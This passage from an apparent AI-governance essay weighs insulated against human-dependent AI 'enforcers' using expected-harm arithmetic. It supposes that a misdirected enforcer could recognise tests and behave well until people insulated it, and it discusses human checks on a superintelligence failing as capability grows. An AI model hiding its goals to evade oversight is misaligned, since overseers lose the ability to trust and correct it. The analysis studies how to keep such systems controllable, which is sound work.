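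The rate of lapses is the easiest of these numbers to estimate, because legislatures and the United Nations have missed or refused many renewals. The harm from opinion shaping is harder to measure, and H is a guess about a disaster that has never happened. The least known are q and s. Nobody has built an enforcer, so there are no failures to count, and s depends on how a superintelligence would treat people who tried to stop it. Tests may not reveal either number if a misdirected enforcer can recognize them and behave well.

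Human sponsors and faults in the enforcer need separate values of s. Suppose that sponsors account for 0.06 of the 0.1 and the check stops 60 per cent of them, while faults account for the other 0.04 and the check stops none. The check then prevents 0.06 × 0.6 × 100 = 3.6 units of harm, just above its cost of 3.4. So dependence can be worth having even if it never restrains the enforcer itself. But if the enforcer's help lets more sponsors succeed, so that the check stops only half of them, it prevents 3 units, which is less than its cost.

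Permanent harm makes the result depend on very small probabilities. If a misdirected enforcer could never be replaced, H might be 5,000, and a check that stopped only 2 per cent of cases would prevent 0.1 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 10 units of harm. However, if each lapse also had a 1 per cent chance of causing an equally permanent disaster, the average harm per lapse would rise from 10 to 60. The total loss from the check would then be 0.14 × 60 + 2 = 10.4, so the check would again not be worth having. Anyone who defends dependence on the basis of the distant future therefore also has to show that lapses are unlikely to end in catastrophe.

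### Choosing between the three

The same figures can compare all three arrangements. Let V be the value of the protection that an enforcer provides in a year, compared with having none, and C the combined cost of lapses and opinion shaping. The net value of each arrangement is

Insulated enforcer: V − qH

Dependent enforcer: V − q(1 − s)H − C

No enforcer: 0

An enforcer is worth building only if V exceeds what it costs. The table shows that cost as the circumstances change, with H = 100 throughout:

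| Circumstances | Cost if insulated | Cost if dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures (q = 0.1, s = 0.5, C = 3.4) | 10 | 8.4 |
| More capable enforcer (s = 0.2) | 10 | 11.4 |
| Better-trusted enforcer (q = 0.01) | 1 | 3.9 |
| Faster threats (each lapse costs 50) | 10 | 14 |
| Faster threats, with a reduced service during lapses | 10 | 8.5 |

With the starting figures, a dependent enforcer is the best choice if V is above 8.4. Below that, people would do better with neither kind of enforcer. If V is 9, for example, an insulated enforcer would do more harm than good, but a dependent one would be worth building.

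Greater capability favours insulation only because the check has stopped working. The loss from an insulated enforcer is still 10, so it is no safer than before, and the founders should not build one if V is below 10. An enforcer that is harder to stop may also do more damage when it goes wrong, which would raise H. Founders who expect s to fall over time could limit the enforcer's upgrades, or plan to retire it before it becomes too hard to stop.

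Greater trust is a much better reason for insulation. When q falls to 0.01, the check does more harm than it could prevent. This is close to the condition on which Forethought would support putting a nightwatchman on every space probe. But years of good behaviour aren't enough to justify that trust, because a misdirected enforcer might behave well until people insulated it. The trust needs another basis, such as a proof about the system or a thorough understanding of how it works.

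Fast threats make lapses more harmful and an enforcer more valuable, since human police are less likely to arrive in time. The table's last row assumes that a reduced service covers the first thirty days of any stop, and that holders correct most mistakes by then. This lowers the share of years with a wrongful stop to about 3 per cent, and dependence again does less harm than insulation. The comparison leaves out harm during those thirty days, so it holds only if the reduced service covers the fastest threats.

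Founders can choose a different arrangement for each duty. If a threat takes months to develop, as many embargoes and arms build-ups do, human inspectors may manage without an AI enforcer. Closing laboratories and seizing chips usually leaves time for people to act, and overreach there could do great harm, so those duties suit an enforcer that depends on human cooperation. A missile shield has only seconds to respond, which might justify letting it operate without that cooperation if it could do little else. If it could also shoot down passenger aircraft, the potential harm from overreach would be too great to leave it without a check.
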